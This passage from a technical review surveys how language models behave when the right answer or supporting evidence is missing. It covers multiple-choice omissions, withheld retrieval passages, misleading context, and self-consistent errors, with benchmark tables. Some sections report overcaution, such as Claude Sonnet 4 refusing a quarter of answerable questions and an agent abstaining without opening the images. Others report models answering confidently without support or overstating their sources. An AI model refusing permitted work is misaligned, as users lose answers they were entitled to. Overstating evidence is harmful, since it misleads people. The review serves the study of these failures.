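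A larger problem is that the reject option does not fit the questions. Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and the list omits vitamin C. The question gives sufficient information, so a model that reads the option literally would be right to avoid it, whereas "None of these" would have been true. This mismatch may partly explain GPT-5's low abstention rate, but the study did not test a second wording that could confirm it.

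The Llama row is also inconsistent. The paper defines wrong answers as everything except abstentions, which should make them 84.4% of the total, but it reports 79.8%. That is less than the 82.8% it reports for confident errors alone. The confident errors would fit within 84.4%, so the row still suggests a very high rate of confident errors, but the exact figures are unreliable.

In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the right answer on the list and warned the models that details might be missing. Even the strongest warning lowered mean confidence by no more than 0.04.

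### How the chance to decline is offered

Newer models do better, but their results depend heavily on the format. Eltahir and colleagues combined the options of five questions about the same long passage into one list of 20 and asked the model to match each question with its answer. They deleted two of the five correct answers and told the model that some questions might have no answer in the list. For comparison, they also asked the same questions separately, each with "none of these" as an option. The table shows how often models answered a question whose answer was missing, and how often they declined to answer one whose answer was present.

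| Model | Answered wrongly, combined list | Answered wrongly, "none" printed | Declined wrongly, combined list | Declined wrongly, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

All eleven text models answered fewer impossible questions when the option was printed, but ten of them also declined more questions they could have answered. The comparison does not isolate the effect of printing the option, because the combined list is also longer than the separate questions and contains plausible answers to neighbouring questions.

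Whether the printed option is an improvement depends on how often the right answer is missing. If it is missing 20% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the combined list would answer 14% of all questions wrongly because no option is right and unnecessarily decline another 4%, for a total of 18%. With the printed option, the figures would be 5% and 13%, also 18% in total, which would be better for someone who minds wrong answers more than unnecessary refusals. At the 40% used in the experiment, the printed option is clearly better even if both errors count equally, with a total of 20% compared with 31% for the combined list.

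Accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. In the combined format, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that had an answer (75.0% and 75.3%), but Flash answered 28% of the impossible ones and Flash-Lite answered 70%. Results also varied by subject. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, answered 17% of the impossible questions about passages but 38% of those from GPQA, the graduate-level science test. All the models ran with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and they might do better with more time to work out an answer before looking for it in the list.

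### Models that only return probabilities

A decision model, such as Jev, returns only probabilities over the options the caller supplies, so it can't write that the list looks wrong, as a chat model can. Munot tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions (Luna). Luna can refuse a request, and then it returns no probabilities.

Jev's probabilities are fairly accurate on ordinary lists. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) collected 279,925 of its answers to questions from 22 datasets. The expected calibration error was 0.028 overall, and the median across datasets was also 0.028. Jev was slightly or strongly overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets. The highest error, 0.279, was on a dataset of emotion labels that are themselves unreliable.

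Munot built some lists from only the wrong options that came with the question, and others from options taken from elsewhere in the dataset. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the options are passages that might support an answer, and from MetaTool, where they are software tools. In 153 of the human-rights cases, none of the ten listed articles had been violated, so those lists needed no editing. Munot used lists both with and without an added "none of the above".

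| Options on the list | Mean confidence without "none": Jev | d1 | Luna | Chose "none" when offered: Jev | d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools borrowed from elsewhere | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Passages borrowed from elsewhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The question's own wrong passages | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles in cases with no violation | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 37% | 7% | 17% |

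Borrowed tools are the clearest example of how a relative score leaves out whether any candidate fits. Jev was on average 78% confident in a tool that had nothing to do with the request. When it had the option to reject such lists, it did so 95% of the time, so it could evidently detect that no tool fitted.

The models rarely chose the extra option in the legal cases, and without it they were more confident on these cases than on any other kind of list. Each case begins with someone's complaint, so the facts usually make at least one article look relevant, and the instruction asks which articles were violated. To reject the whole list, a model has to judge whether a violation took place, which is much harder than spotting an irrelevant tool.

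Luna's averages exclude the requests it refused. It refused 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of borrowed options (46%), compared with about 4% of the lists that were neither borrowed nor made up of identical copies. Munot resent one refused request with small changes, and Luna answered when the list contained a fitting passage or "none of the above". This suggests that it refuses partly because nothing on the list fits. If so, its mean confidence of 0.71 on borrowed passages makes it look worse than it is, since those refusals are not counted. However, Luna gives no reason when it refuses, so a program that calls it cannot distinguish these refusals from others.

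In another test, Munot deleted only the highest-scoring of two or more right options. With Jev on HotpotQA, the average score of the next right passage rose from 0.17 to 0.66, although neither the question nor the passage had changed. The increase was desirable here because the passage was right, but a wrong option's score can rise in the same way.

When the right answer is removed, the option that gains most is usually the runner-up. In *JevCascade*, Li and Chen (2026) tested six families of open decision models on lists of different lengths. They took each model's ranking of the full list, removed the options missing from a shorter list, and predicted that the model would choose the highest-ranked option left. This method predicted accuracy on the shorter lists to within 4.2 percentage points in their main comparison. Using the original probabilities instead of the ranking gave errors of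 21 points. If the ranking is equally stable when the deleted option is the right one, the model will pick its original second choice.

Jev's scores are less stable than this suggests. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tracked the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival on close questions while adding other options. One extra option typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and a list of 255 options changed them by a factor of about 2.8. A paraphrase of the rival took its share of probability mostly from the rival. The right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the renormalisation formula predicts a fall to about 0.49.

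The same study also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, which gives each one an absolute score. The other options then had almost no influence on an option's score, but picking the option with the highest score was right 8.7 percentage points less often than the usual method. These absolute scores are also not well calibrated. Munot found an average gap of 8 to 18 points between the stated probability and the observed share of right options, excluding the many scores below 0.1.

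Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, suggests that Jev's probabilities don't reflect its doubt even when the list is complete. Porcedda wrote 365 true-or-false items that contain enough information, such as the number of objects of each kind in a collection, to calculate the exact probability of "true". Jev's probabilities were off by 24 points on average when it had to choose between "True" and "False", but by only 8 when it answered a plain yes-or-no question about the same items.

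The errors followed the curve expected if Jev assigned some probability to "uncertain", dropped it and rescaled the rest. For example, a split of 0.40 true, 0.37 uncertain and 0.23 false would become 0.63 true and 0.37 false. A caller who sees 0.63 would act as if the statement were true, when its real probability might be 0.40. Correcting for the curve reduced the average error from 24 points to 12. "True" and "False" cover every case, so the list does not omit the right answer in the usual sense. Porcedda fitted the curve to the benchmark's own items and describes the account as observational, so it does not show that Jev contains a hidden third option.

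Deußer and colleagues found good calibration on a different task, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with these results. Most of their questions had a clear answer, and they checked only the probability of the option that Jev chose. Porcedda checked whether Jev could reproduce probabilities such as 0.4, which seldom matter on a question with a clear answer.

Jev also returns a separate confidence score, which cannot reveal an omission either. According to *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), it depends only on the highest probability and the number of options K:

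$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Two lists with the same length and top probability get the same score, whether or not they include the right answer. That study used version 1.14.0 of Jev, while Munot, Deußer and colleagues and the study of irrelevant alternatives all used 1.13.0, so some of the numbers may have changed. Tang and Zheng note that nobody outside the company knows how Jev works or what data it was trained on, which makes it hard to predict how a new version will behave.

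### Deleted answers and naturally missing ones

A deletion test measures the effect of removing the right answer from a given question's list, because the two lists it compares are otherwise the same. It does not show how a system will behave on lists where its own generator missed the right answer. Those lists differ from edited ones in at least two ways, and the differences have opposite effects.

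Deletion tests may make scorers look better than they are in use. A generator tends to miss the right answer on hard questions, which are often hard for the scorer too. Researchers usually delete answers from a random sample of questions, including many easy ones that the model can answer correctly, so it could detect that the right answer is missing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used only questions that each model reliably got right, which gave the models the best possible chance of detecting the deletion, and most still failed.

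On the other hand, exam writers choose wrong options to tempt people who are unsure, while a retriever that fails may return passages about something else entirely. Munot's results suggest that a system can easily reject such passages if it has a way to do so. In such cases, a deletion test on exam questions could make the problem look worse than it is.

Even when the right answer is present, accuracy depends heavily on where the wrong options come from. Choosing among 15 labels for requests to a voice assistant, one of Li and Chen's small models was right 86.4% of the time when the wrong labels were picked at random, but 62.2% of the time when the list consisted of the 15 labels the model itself had ranked highest, because those lists were full of close alternatives. A generator's list is more like the model's own top 15, since it contains the answers the model ranks as most plausible.

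Li and Chen also tested lists that could lack the right label. On one set of requests, a random list of 15 labels contained the right one only 26.9% of the time. The model chose it in 81.5% of those cases, so it was right about 22% of the time overall. For the short list to give higher accuracy than the complete list, it would have to contain the right label at least 78% of the time.

Few studies include lists that were incomplete from the start, and their results vary widely. Deußer and colleagues had Jev sort requests from the CLINC150 dataset into 150 kinds, with an extra "out of scope" option. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that fit none of the 150 kinds. Like the borrowed tools, these requests differed from the listed options mostly in topic. On the legal cases, where no answer had been deleted either, Jev chose "none of the above" 37% of the time. *Decision Models vs.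 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports weaker evidence from 25 dialogues, where Jev gave more probability to "not applicable" when more human raters had chosen it (a rank correlation of 0.62).

Jev did worse on both sets of naturally incomplete lists than on any of Munot's edited ones, where it chose "none of the above" at least 84% of the time. The subjects differ too much to attribute the difference to editing alone. A developer can make a fairer comparison within one system by collecting lists that originally lacked the right answer, deleting the answer from some that had it, and checking whether the scorer rejects both kinds equally often. If it rejects the edited lists more often, a threshold chosen on them will let through too many errors in use.

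## Experiments that withhold the supporting documents

Researchers can run a similar test on retrieval systems by keeping the question and withholding the documents that support its answer. The results are harder to interpret than those from a multiple-choice test, because a language model can still answer from memory, and the remaining documents may cover the right subject without answering the question.

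*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of the question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. If the second passage is replaced with one about an award the film won, both passages are still relevant, but neither contains a birth year. A typical retriever doesn't signal the missing evidence, because it returns the closest passages even when its collection doesn't contain the answer.

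*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the supplied passages. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not add connections that the passages lack. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the passages add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

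The definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a deployed system can apply it without an answer key. For the same reason, a passage containing a wrong answer can count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues needed an automatic rater to apply the definition to large datasets. They tested candidates on 115 question-context pairs that people had labelled. In many of these pairs, the passages were closely related to the question but did not answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the passages agreed with the labels on 81%, and this method requires the answer key.

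The rater then sorted 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where many answers require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions, whose source pages people had chosen, but for only 45% of the MuSiQue questions, even though their passages came with the dataset.

### Fewer abstentions once documents arrive

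Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024. When the models received documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Part of this fall is desirable, because the documents often contain the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without current information has good reason to abstain and most of the documents were sufficient. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy results, in which Claude correctly answered about half or more of the questions in every dataset.

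The hand-labelled questions are more informative, because they show what the models did when the context was insufficient.

| Model | Sufficient context: right | abstained | wrong | Insufficient context: right | abstained | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |

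All three models abstained far more often on questions with insufficient context, so they detected many of the gaps. Gemini and Claude still answered more than a third of those questions wrongly. There were only 52 such questions, too few to rank the models reliably.

### Right answers without sufficient documents

On the three larger datasets, the leading models were right on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in some cases the rater had mislabelled the context. Sometimes the passages supplied part of the answer and the model knew the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses, but the model had to know their television roles. On the harder, hand-labelled questions in the table, the models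 were right only 10–23% of the time.

A system that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 83% of the questions with sufficient context and 50% of those without it. Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would reduce the share of all questions it answered correctly from about 65% to 37%.

Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals. One is the model's own estimate c of the probability that its answer is right. The other is a label s, which is 1 if a rater judges the context sufficient and 0 if not. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, turns them into a probability of error:

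$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)$$

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The system abstains when the estimated risk is too high. Suppose the three weights are 2, −4 and −1. An answer with a confidence of 0.50 and sufficient context then has an estimated risk of 27%. With insufficient context, an answer needs a confidence of 0.75 to have the same risk. The system can therefore still answer when the documents are insufficient, but it needs more confidence to do so.

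When both answered the same share of questions, the combined rule was usually more accurate than confidence alone. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions, and over 10% for the open model Gemma 2 27B at its most selective settings. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it was right on only 18% of the questions and the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero.

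### Missing passages and misleading ones

The sufficiency label cannot reveal that a passage is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and misleading evidence on the same questions. Three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, received 1,000 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with five passages, in four versions:

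- **Full:** all five passages support the answer, with repeats where the dataset had fewer than five.
- **Partly degraded:** three passages support the answer, and the other two are passages that the retriever ranked highly but that lack it.
- **Missing:** all five lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** four lack the answer, and the fifth is a supporting passage in which software has replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

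In one misleading passage, for example, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the questions.

The models had to either answer or abstain, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives averages across the models and datasets. The answering rates in its last two rows cover only the 532 questions.

| Passages | Answering rate, no advice on abstaining | Answering rate, told to abstain if information is lacking | Calibration error with that instruction |
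|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92% | 79% | 0.42 |
| Partly degraded | 91% | 79% | 0.42 |
| Missing | 6% | under 1% | 0.69 |
| Misleading | 58% | 42% | 0.74 |

Without advice on abstaining, partially degrading the context only slightly reduced the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, from 56.9% to 54.9%. This was a mild test because the degraded context still contained all the supporting passages. Across all the prompts Setiawan tried, only 4% of answers were right when the context was misleading, and 60% repeated the planted error.

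With full context, the instruction to abstain also turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 46% of those answers had been right.

Setiawan reports calibration errors rather than average confidence, and counts a proper abstention as correct. When the passages were missing, nearly every response was a proper abstention, so an error of 0.69 implies an average confidence of about 0.3. That is poor calibration, but it would not mislead a user into trusting a wrong answer. The result for misleading passages is more worrying, because if abstentions there also had a confidence of about 0.3, the answers must have averaged about 0.8 to produce an error of 0.74.

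The instruction told the models to abstain if the context lacked enough information. The altered passage, though misleading, had enough by Joren and colleagues' definition, so the models did not disobey the instruction when they answered from it. Often nothing in the other four passages contradicted it. The models could compare it with their own knowledge, but they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages.

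Setiawan made the system abstain when the model was confident in an answer from memory that differed from its answer from the passages. This reduced the answering rate to 13% with misleading context, but also from 79% to 33% with full context. The check rejects many answers that retrieval has corrected, which removes much of the benefit of retrieval.

### Passages that nearly answer the question

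Chen and colleagues found far more unwarranted answers than Setiawan found when passages were missing. They told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the models answered 40% to 99% of the time. They also refused to answer up to 30% of another 300 questions whose evidence was sufficient.

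A likely reason for the difference is how close the passages came to an answer. Setiawan removed every supporting passage, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient sets keep some supporting passages, as in the *Parasite* example, or pair a passage with a question that someone wrote to look answerable from it. The prompts and most of the models also differed, so the comparison cannot prove this.

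*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It asks models, for example, which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and gives them five diseases and "Not enough information to tell" as options. The reference answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the supplied page mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters declined to answer much less often when the page named the disease's broader family than when it named neither the disease nor its family. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 84% to 55%. The two conditions used different questions, so the researchers subtracted how often each model declined the same questions without a page. After this adjustment, the average difference was 13.8 percentage points.

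They then took 130 pages that did name the disease and made two versions of each, one that replaced the name with that of the broader disease family and one that deleted every sentence mentioning the disease. Replacement produced 17.4 points fewer abstentions than deletion. Since the question and options stayed the same, the broader name must have prompted the extra answers.

When the page named only the disease's family, 45–59% of answers were right, compared with 84–95% when it named the disease itself. Telling the models to decline when the page gave only a broad category did not solve the problem. When the researchers removed the list of options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only its family. The list therefore seems to have contributed to the wrong answers by giving the models specific diseases to guess from.

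### Why searches seldom turn up a reason to abstain

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system that can search again discovers that it should abstain. It uses 594 questions that have no definite answer and 594 similar ones that do. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts, rest on false premises or leave out necessary details. This differs from withholding documents, because no document could supply a right answer.

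Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the average abstention rate fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%, so the harm from search was small for most models.

In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it pointed out that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, and described them as animals that eat cotton rats.

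Xie and colleagues suggest that such errors arise because documents mostly record what people know and rarely mention what is unknown. They had a language model classify the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13–22% contained any sign that the question could not be answered. When all the documents for a question contained such a sign, the models abstained 89–99% of the time, compared with 16–20% when none did. Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since an obviously absurd question is easier to refuse and may also be more likely to retrieve a document showing that it cannot be answered.

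As a more direct test, the researchers added ten generated documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the retriever seldom ranked these documents highly. Changing the prompt raised abstention more, from 50% to 60–63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

A system whose collection lacks a document should face the same shortage of warnings, because nothing in the passages it retrieves will show that another passage is missing.

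### Unwarranted answers and unnecessary refusals

When questions are about real things, it is hard to tell whether a model answered from the documents or from memory. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *LIT-RAGBench* by inventing the companies, products and people in their questions. The benchmark has 54 answerable questions, the same 54 with their supporting passages removed, and six with contradictory or incomplete passages. They instruct the model to rely on the passages and to say so when it can't answer. The table averages the results for the Japanese originals and their English translations.

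| Model | Failed to abstain when it should have | Refused an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 21% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at abstaining, but it also refused more answerable questions than any other model. Across both languages, it gave five fewer unwarranted answers than GPT-5 but made 21 more unnecessary refusals. With this mix of questions, its extra caution would be worthwhile only if an unwarranted answer did more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily good at noticing when supporting documents are missing.

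Claude refused 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese but 37% of the same questions in English translation. The benchmark is small, so a single question changes a model's score in one language by almost two points.

### Current models and the wording of the prompt

Asking the same question with and without its supporting documents shows how their absence affects one model with one prompt. It does not give an error rate for current systems, which use newer models, different instructions and their own retrievers. Most of these studies also record only whether the model answered, so they cannot show how many unwarranted answers it gave with high confidence.

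Newer models can abstain when they should, but some abstain too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on using satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use. Twelve of the questions have insufficient evidence, and each model attempted each one three times. Ten of the 12 models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, including Claude Opus 5.5 (35) and GPT-6 Astra (36). Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

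On 41 answerable questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of its runs, compared with 8.1% for GPT-6 Sol. In a larger group of questions about recognising land from images, Astra had opened no image in 95% of the runs where it abstained.

How often a model makes unsupported claims can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and gave them reference material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When the prompt told them to answer only from the material and to point out any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Setiawan's basic prompt already told models to use only the context and offered "abstain" as an option, which may explain why those models rarely answered when the passages were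 missing.

Mohammadi's pilot had only 30 cases, and the results depended on which model graded the answers. The original judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stricter judge, Haiku's rate of unsupported claims was 85% without the instruction and 2% with it. By Sonnet's grading, Haiku still added an unsupported claim to 17% of the parts that the material did cover, even with the instruction. Often the answer overstated the source, as when "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no".

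Earlier messages in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a confident statement in an earlier assistant message lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user message raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41.3 points, but that message asked the model to confirm a claim, so some of the abstentions may have been replies that it could not confirm the claim.

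A model can give the right answer without using the evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude agents still received credit for the original answer in 77% of cases after the researchers withdrew the data needed to reach it. Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" reduced this to 31%. On some questions about genes, the agents still found the expected answer by ruling out the others. This may be useful to someone who only wants an answer, but it is a failure in a test of whether an agent can draw conclusions from data.

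### Detecting a gap before answering

Training the answering model to abstain is one remedy, but it has to be repeated for each new model. Chen and colleagues instead built RINSE, a separate scorer that reads the question and passages before the model answers. It adds up three scores with equal weight, after adjusting them for the number of passages:

- **Coverage:** whether some passage supports each part of the question.
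- **Answer span:** whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer.
- **Combined reading:** whether the internal state of a small language model, after it reads the best passages together, resembles its state on sufficient evidence.

Such a scorer is hard to test because the way researchers remove evidence can reveal which examples lack it. In one dataset, the number of passages alone ranked the sufficient set above the insufficient one 89% of the time. Swapping in an unrelated question leaves a different clue, which is how many of the question's words appear in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the share of shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99% of the time, but from unanswerable questions that people had written specifically for the passage only 57% of the time.

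Chen and colleagues therefore paired sufficient and insufficient versions of the same example and tried to control such clues. On average across six datasets, RINSE gave the sufficient version the higher score in 83.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. GPT-6 Luna, using Joren and colleagues' prompt, scored 78.4%. Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, and both versions got the same label in 26–57% of pairs. Each of these ties counted as half a success. A finer rating might have narrowed or closed the gap.

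Some clues remained in the HotpotQA pairs, where a simple measure of word overlap ranked 94% correctly, compared with 85% for RINSE. On only the pairs that tied on that measure, RINSE scored 78% and Luna 71%. On sets of passages from real retrievers, RINSE scored 81% and Luna 80%.

Deciding whether to answer a new question is harder than ranking two versions of one example, because the decision needs a single threshold that works across unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues used RINSE as a gate in front of the 12 models they had tested. The gate lowered the average answering rate from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient.

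If the evidence is insufficient for 20% of questions, the gate prevents 2.5 unwarranted answers per 100 questions and blocks about 6 that the evidence could have supported. If it is insufficient for half of them, the gate prevents about 6 and blocks about 4.

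## When repeated samples agree on a wrong answer

Checking whether repeated samples agree requires only the model, whereas a gate like RINSE requires retrieved passages. Many systems report the majority answer's share of the samples as their confidence.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings. They draw ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simpler version of their method, if group k holds a share p_k of the answers, the semantic entropy is

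$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers mean the same thing, and it rises as their meanings differ more. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

Voting and semantic entropy both assume that a model's errors vary from sample to sample. This is true of some errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They built semantic entropy to detect such arbitrary errors, and they state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because its training data repeated a common misconception.

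The table shows the values of three measures for ten samples. The last column is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new.

| Ten samples | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 10% | 2.30 | 1 |
| Split 6, 2, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| All the same and right | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| All the same and wrong | 100% | 0 | 0 |

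Ten identical wrong answers produce the most confident reading that each measure can give. They are also a case of omission.

A wrong answer can win a vote without being unanimous. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If its mistakes scatter widely, no wrong answer comes close to 40%, and a vote over many samples will nearly always pick the right one. If its mistakes are all the same answer, that answer comes up 60% of the time. Accuracy then falls from 40% with a single sample to 25% with a majority vote of 11 samples and about 7% with a majority vote of 51.

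Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on most of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. This happened on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly (from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen), because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. High agreement did not identify those questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the vote was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing.

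The test is very hard for these small models, but Ding found a similar problem with a larger model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%), although the two models were about equally accurate overall. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

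### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call the extreme case a self-consistent error. They record the model's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most probable next token, and then draw 15 random samples. An error is self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing. They drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which allows moderate variation. With more variation, fewer errors would meet the definition.

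They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. For example, if a larger model made 5 inconsistent errors instead of 20 but still made 10 self-consistent ones, its total errors would halve, but the share that repeated sampling cannot expose would double from a third to two-thirds.

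Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.79 | 0.92 |
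| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. These errors have close to the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so the errors look slightly safer than the right answers. The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition doesn't force them to fail. Token probabilities and P(True) both became much less useful, and even a classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on labelled answers did worse.

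Their remedy, in the last row, relies on a second model making different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. The method feeds the question and the first model's answer to the second model and trains a classifier on the internal state that results. The final error score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores:

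$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the second model, and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869 and the best value of λ was 1, so the first model's state added nothing. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge, not only from its being a different model. The method also needs labelled answers for training and access to the second model's internal state, which many commercial services do not provide.

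### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Tan and colleagues do not establish why models repeat an error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests one possible cause, the chain of reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. The study uses Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so the comparison is not affected by differences in training, as it would be between a reasoning model and a separate ordinary one. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from each of two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. Four other models answered the same problems eight times each for comparison, bringing the total to 74,944 answers.

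The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Five wrong answers that split 3, 1, 1 score 6/20, or 0.3. The table shows the averages for Qwen3. The first three datasets contain maths problems with open-ended answers, and the other two are multiple-choice.

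| Dataset | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

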